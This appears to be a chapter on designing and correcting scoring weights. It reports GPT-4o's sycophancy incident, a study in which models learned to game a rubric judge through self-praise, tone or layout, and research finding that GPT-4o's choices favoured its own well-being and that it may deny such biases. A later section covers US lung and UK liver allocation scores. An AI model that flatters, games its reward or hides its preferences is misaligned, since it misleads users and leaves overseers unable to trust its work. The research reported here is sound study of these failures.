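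The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the reward used. OpenAI overrode the experts' judgement, which was more independent of the training signal.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to experts' hands-on judgement, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

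OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed only the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, calls any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

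### Gaming a rubric

Developers also train models on tasks with no automatic test of correctness, such as giving medical advice. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer against a written rubric. If the judge has a hidden preference for some style, the trained model can learn that style instead of improving its answers. Such preferences are hard to study because several usually affect the scores at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer.

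Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a known preference to the reward:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge using the rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and answer health questions, using one feature at a time.

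Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations. The researchers dated its start to the training step at which the bonus had raised the average reward by a set amount and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two conditions and chose the step that came up most often. They then used separate benchmarks to measure how well each trained model did the task.

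| Task | Feature | Start of gaming | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No bonus | None | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | No bonus | None | 47.4 |
| Health | Friendly tone | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |

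Every model that gamed its reward scored lower than the model trained without a bonus. On instructions, all three also fell below the untrained model's 31.7. On health, two of the three still beat the untrained model's 42.8, so a designer who compared those two only with the untrained model would have seen an improvement.

Gaming tended to begin earlier when good answers contained the feature early in training. The size of the bonus also affected when gaming began. For particular words in the health task, it began at step 133 with a weight of 0.3 and at step 70 with a weight of 1. Reducing the error in the reward delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it.

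The clean score also comes from a language model, so the researchers checked it against their own judgement. Two of them split the answers from 24 randomly sampled training steps and scored them with the same rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This supports using the clean score to follow broad trends, but it doesn't show whether the judge was more generous to gamed answers, which would hide a loss of quality. The lower benchmark scores are therefore important as separate evidence. The dates in the table depend much less on the clean score's accuracy, because the reward exceeds that score by exactly the bonus.

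The researchers also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads training logs and runs its own analyses. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. Its better version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed-layout run, where its estimate was 82 steps late. General coding agents also found gaming in every run but estimated its start less accurately, with average errors between 33 and 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the gaming in half the runs, and giving it the rewards didn't help.

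These results provide little evidence about false alarms. All six runs contained gaming, and the researchers did not report testing the detector on the two combinations where none appeared. Each run also had only one added preference, whereas ordinary judges may have several.

### Utilities inferred from forced choices

Researchers can also examine a finished model without access to its training by asking it to choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

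They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. It resembles the Bradley-Terry model but lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others. The utilities predicted unseen choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

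To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for that good. Two quantities of different goods are equivalent when their curves give the same utility. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. They also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people if someone asks it directly.

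The size of such a ratio depends heavily on how strongly the model's choices respond to quantity. If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first equals e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. When the b's differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is about 1.6 if a is 1 and about 12 if a is 0.2. If a model's choices barely depend on whether an option saves 10 lives or 100, its a is small, so even a slight preference between countries produces an extreme exchange rate. Designers should therefore check that choices respond sensibly to quantities before they interpret the ratio as a measure of relative value.

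### Wording, order and context

A model's answers, and therefore the utilities inferred from them, may depend on how researchers phrase the questions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, changed the labels of the options and placed the questions after long extracts of software code. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the broad ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on superficial wording, but a correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes can be high even if the exchange rate between two similar ones changes a lot.

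The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues reply that models express indifference this way when they must choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and the utilities then predicted other choices better. That result supports averaging but doesn't prove indifference, because averaging would also help if a model had a weak preference and a separate bias towards one letter.

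More recent work has found context effects that averaging over order cannot remove. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between ordinary and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure instead of practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. People show similar effects, and a special occasion can be a good reason to spend more. But a designer still has to measure trade-offs in the contexts where the agent will work, because those measured elsewhere may not apply.

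Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested amounts instead of simple choices. They studied agents that ask a language model how much a particular person would pay for something. If the model estimates that the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make the person indifferent to exchanging them. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements. The judgements were about other people's preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the orderly choices in *Utility Engineering*. Designers should still test amounts directly before relying on a language model's exchange rate.

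### Whether the utilities predict actions

Even perfectly consistent answers are of limited use if they don't predict what an agent does. Mazeika and colleagues offered some evidence that such answers are predictive. They asked models open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, and compared each answer with the model's utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these were still questions about preferences, and the models had no task to carry out.

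In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferred outcomes affect a model's work. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of unseen choices on average, so the newer models had orderly rankings, as the 2025 models did.

The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome ranked high in that model's utilities in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes. The table shows how often the first kind of prompt produced the better entry in this comparison and three others.

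| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong request for effort or none | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any combination of model and task. The other comparisons show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. The last row also shows that an outcome mentioned in the prompt can affect the work, though developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes.

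The experiment is strong evidence against treating utilities measured by forced choice as incentives. It provides less evidence about trade-offs between actions, because the models never had to give up one outcome to get another. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The utilities may therefore predict some decisions but not effort.

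*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing trade-offs in action. It examines whether preferences estimated from choice tasks are consistent with those inferred from strategic games. The choice-task estimates allow for some random answers, so not every odd choice counts as a preference.

The difference between answers and actions also matters when developers try to correct a model's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model to match the votes of an assembly of American citizens simulated by a language model, and report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. They measured success by the model's answers to further forced choices, so a developer who used this method would still need to check whether the model's actions had changed.

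Designers can make that check with test cases like the van's. Suppose a language model dispatches the van, and its forced choices imply that C is 10 million minutes. The designer can give it the real booking tool and pairs of roads with break-even values from 1 to 20 million minutes, varying the order of the pairs and the surrounding instructions. If the model books the safer road only when preventing a collision takes less than 2 million minutes, its bookings imply a C of 2 million, and the designer should use that figure to predict the van's behavior.

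## Correcting weights after deployment: two organ allocation scores

Public bodies that allocate donor organs publish far more about their scoring rules than OpenAI did about GPT-4o's rewards. The US score for lungs and the UK score for livers each reduce a patient's details to one number that determines who is offered an organ first. These scores are useful examples because officials documented their choice of objective, their tests and their later corrections, although neither score can learn, plan or search for loopholes.

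### The US lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation rules, introduced its lung composite allocation score on 9 March 2023. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) gives the original weights.

| Attribute | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year on the waiting list | 25 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 |
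| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Cost of travel | 5 |
| Other effects of distance | 5 |

In its *Request for Feedback*, OPTN invited the public to take part in the project and planned to construct the weights by several methods. According to Valapour, several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from people's choices, led to the combined 15 points for blood type, antibodies and height. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses data for OPTN, then simulated versions that gave distance 10, 15 or 20 points and weighted urgency either the same as survival after a transplant or twice as much.

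Blood type matters because type O patients can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, who are half of all donors. Type AB patients can receive lungs from anyone. The old rules generally put patients with the donor's own blood type first. The new score dropped that priority and gave points for being hard to match:

points = 5 × (100ˣ − 1)/99,

where x is the share of donors with an incompatible blood type. A patient would get all 5 points only if no donor were compatible. For type O, x is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.455 points. Type B gets 0.244, type A 0.046 and type AB none. The weight on blood type was 5 on paper, but blood type could never separate two patients by even half a point.

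Survival after a transplant earns 25 points for 1,826 days, or one point for every 73 days, so type O's advantage over type AB was worth only 33 days of expected survival. OPTN's lung committee had considered giving blood type more weight, but the simulation predicted that type O patients would receive transplants at a higher rate under every version, so more weight seemed likely to disadvantage patients with other blood types.

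### What monitoring found

The committee had decided to track transplants by blood type, and in July 2023 it received figures for the first three months. Compared with the three months before launch, transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type had risen. Type O's share of transplants had fallen from 45.8% to 35.4%, although about half the patients on the list were type O. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients had dropped from 86.3% to 67.5%.

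These percentages imply that total transplants rose from about 670 to 780, so the total alone would have looked like a success. The drop of 32 type O transplants could be due to chance, but the fall in type O's share is about four times its standard error.

The registry's analysts then found that their simulation had matched patients with lungs from donors of any blood type. The predicted gain for type O patients came from transplants that doctors would never perform.

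Swanner reports that changing the scale generally helped type O patients more than raising the weight, without increasing deaths on the waiting list. Arithmetic explains part of this. Type O earned only 9.1% of the available points, so the weight would have had to be 55 to give type O patients 5 points. The committee kept the weight at 5 and proposed a new formula:

points = 5 × (25^(x/0.5002) − 1)/24

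Because x is exactly 0.5002 for type O, those patients now got the full 5 points. Type B got 2.24 and type A got 0.30. Type O's advantage over type AB rose from 33 days of expected survival to a year. A straight-line scale would have given type B 3.83 points, but it raised the estimated median distance between donor and recipient hospitals to 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen formula.

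Minutes from OPTN (2023) record concerns that type O patients would get too many points. The change took effect on 27 September (UNOS, *Implementation notice*, 2023). OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale* reports that transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months, while death rates on the waiting list stayed similar or fell for every blood type. The median distance was 417 nautical miles, close to the estimate. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the new points.

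The original score had a weighting error, because its scale for blood type ran far beyond any patient's actual value. A prediction error in the simulation hid it. The score did count blood type, so the problem was not a missing attribute.

Two simple tests could have caught the problem before launch. Analysts could have counted the incompatible transplants in the simulation's output and checked that the number was close to zero. They could also have taken real lists of candidates from past donations and reordered them by the new score, as the registry did when it compared possible corrections. Real lists already exclude nearly all incompatible patients, so this test would have avoided the simulation's mistake.

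Even the corrected score treats blood type and height separately, although a patient who is hard to match on both may have very few possible donors. MLO's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* (2024) describes a proposal to estimate the supply of compatible organs from blood type and height together.

### The price of distance

In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN documented a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence, with staff bypassing the ranked list. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) notes that this may have confounded monitoring of access for type O patients. If staff don't follow the ranking, poor outcomes don't necessarily mean the score is bad.

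The lung committee had proposed further help for type O patients, but OPTN's Board wanted to simplify logistics first. On 20 November 2025, the Board approved an emergency change that raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and reduced all the other weights proportionally. The change also replaced the two scales for distance with one. The table shows the results of the old and new formulas at three distances.

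| Distance between hospitals | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nautical miles | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 400 nautical miles | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 7.2 | 3.8 |

The weight rose by half, but the penalty for being 1,000 miles away instead of 400 rose sevenfold, from 1.3 points to 9. Suppose two patients are candidates for a type O lung and differ only in blood type and distance. The old formulas ranked a type O patient 1,000 miles away above a type AB patient 400 miles away. The new formulas reverse that order, because the 9-point penalty exceeds the 4.72 points that blood type is now worth at most. Comparing only the published weights would not reveal this reversal.

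The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* objects that the Board acted without prior public comment and despite the lung committee's unanimous opposition. The Board set the change to expire 12 months after taking effect unless the Board makes it permanent, amends it or replaces it following public comment. In OPTN's monitoring plan, the new period starts on 7 May 2026.

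### The UK liver score

The UK has used its Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018, mainly to offer livers from brain-dead donors to adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered. Livers could go to the sickest patients, to those likely to live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most life from one. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by gain reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised years of life in a simulation. The NHS chose that goal:

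benefit = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant,

with both terms limited to five years. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* Their coefficients look like weights, but they are estimates of how each fact affects survival, much like the van's collision rates. The value judgement is in the formula, which counts every day within five years equally and ignores every later day.

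In an invented example of that limit's effect, two patients have the same expected survival in the first five years after a transplant, but the older one is likely to die sooner without one.

| Average days alive | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 900 | 300 |
| With a transplant, first five years | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Benefit over five years | 700 | 1,300 |
| With a transplant, whole life | 11,000 | 4,000 |
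| Benefit over whole life | 10,100 | 3,700 |

PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) argues that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. According to the response, the designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme. A longer horizon would need predictions even further ahead and would favour the young by a margin some older patients would consider unfair.

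### The ranking of cancer patients

Soon after launch, the scheme's monitoring committee noticed that few livers were going to patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer. These patients made up 21% of the patients in a later analysis but received 12% of the transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) traced much of the problem to the survival predictions.

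The prediction model starts with a survival curve for a reference patient, such as a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease, and adjusts it for each patient's characteristics. The curve depends on the year the reference patient joined the list. Most patients die, receive a transplant or leave the list within two years, so there is little data on survival without a transplant after that. Statisticians simulated 14 versions of the score, including the four below.

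| Version | Cancer patients ranked first | Deaths or removals from the list | Estimated years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score then in use | 5% of livers | 49 | 4,086 |
| Original data, 2006–2008 baseline for other patients | 15% | 51 | 3,867 |
| Original data, 2009–2012 baseline for other patients | 24% | 52 | 3,659 |
| Recommended version | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

The second and third versions differ only in the baseline years for patients without cancer, yet the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first rose from 15% to 24%. A sensitivity analysis of the baseline year could have revealed this instability before launch, because the original data were already available.

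The recommended version used data from more recent patients and took its baseline curves from published research. NHS Blood and Transplant considered these curves more clinically plausible. It also rejected versions that ranked cancer patients first for too few or too many livers relative to their share of the list. It estimated that the recommended version would produce 200 fewer years of life than the score then in use. The benefit formula does not include proportional access for cancer patients, a separate objective that officials pursued partly through their choice of prediction model.

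A low ranking for cancer patients may be justified. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that US cancer patients still have shorter waits and lower death rates than other patients, and argues that ranking by benefit could save years of life. The paper uses a single model for patients with and without cancer, while the UK uses separate models.

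Cancer patients are older on average, so giving them more livers left fewer for younger patients. People under 50 received 29% of the actual transplants and 24% in the recommended simulation. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes liver specialist Palak Trivedi as saying it was impossible for patients under 45 to score high enough for priority. That seems too strong, because 39% of patients aged 17 to 29 received livers in the recommended simulation, although 63% of those in their sixties did.

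### The dispute and the review

The new predictions took effect in October 2022. The following March, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, criticised the score and called for transparency. A reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), argued that livers are so scarce that any adjustment helps one patient by harming another. This is true of any allocation rule, so it doesn't show that the existing ranking is right.

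Some results also support the score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplants did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before. The pandemic disrupted part of the period after the change.

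In 2025 a formal review recommended replacing the scheme's design. PSC Support's response to the draft, *NLOS*, endorses its proposals for a score that measures need, includes quality of life and doesn't use unadjusted age. It also supports an appeals process and a public score calculator. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and named Ian Rowe, one of the critics in *The Lancet*, as a leader of the implementation. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the rule for non-emergency patients.

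The liver score relied on unstable survival estimates, gives no weight to life after five years, and omits quality of life. Better data can correct only the first of these faults. Before launch, doctors could have compared pairs of imaginary patients who differed only in age or in whether they had cancer, and analysts could have checked how the ranking changed with a horizon longer than five years.

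### Subgroups, thresholds and authority

Monitoring has to report outcomes for each group that a weight might harm. OPTN found its error because it had planned to count transplants by blood type. For its 2025 change, it plans to report results by age, height, antibodies, region and other characteristics, and to measure how often staff bypass the list. It also divides the results into periods between policy changes, so that it doesn't mix the effects of different sets of weights.

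Officials should decide in advance which results will make them act. OPTN's plan for monitoring the corrected blood type points lists nine measures but no threshold for any of them. Suppose it had agreed to investigate if type O's share of transplants fell below 42% in a quarter. With 780 transplants and a true share of 45.8%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one quarter in 60. The observed share of 35.4% would have triggered one immediately. But with 20 independent subgroups and the same false-alarm rate for each, at least one alarm would occur by chance in 28% of quarters. Officials should therefore investigate an alarm before changing any weight.

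Someone also needs the authority and the means to make the change. OPTN corrected the blood type points about 11 weeks after its monitoring report. UK officials agreed in November 2019 to set up a group to update the liver predictions, and the update took effect almost three years later. In September 2025, PSC Support complained that other agreed adjustments had waited more than five years and called for computer systems that could handle changes.

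Quick changes need testing too. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme and took eight days to remove it. Rerunning stored cases before the update could have revealed the altered rankings. In May 2023, officials set the liver model's factor for being in hospital to zero, although it was statistically significant. Officials should record whether each such change corrects a prediction or expresses a new judgement about who should come first.
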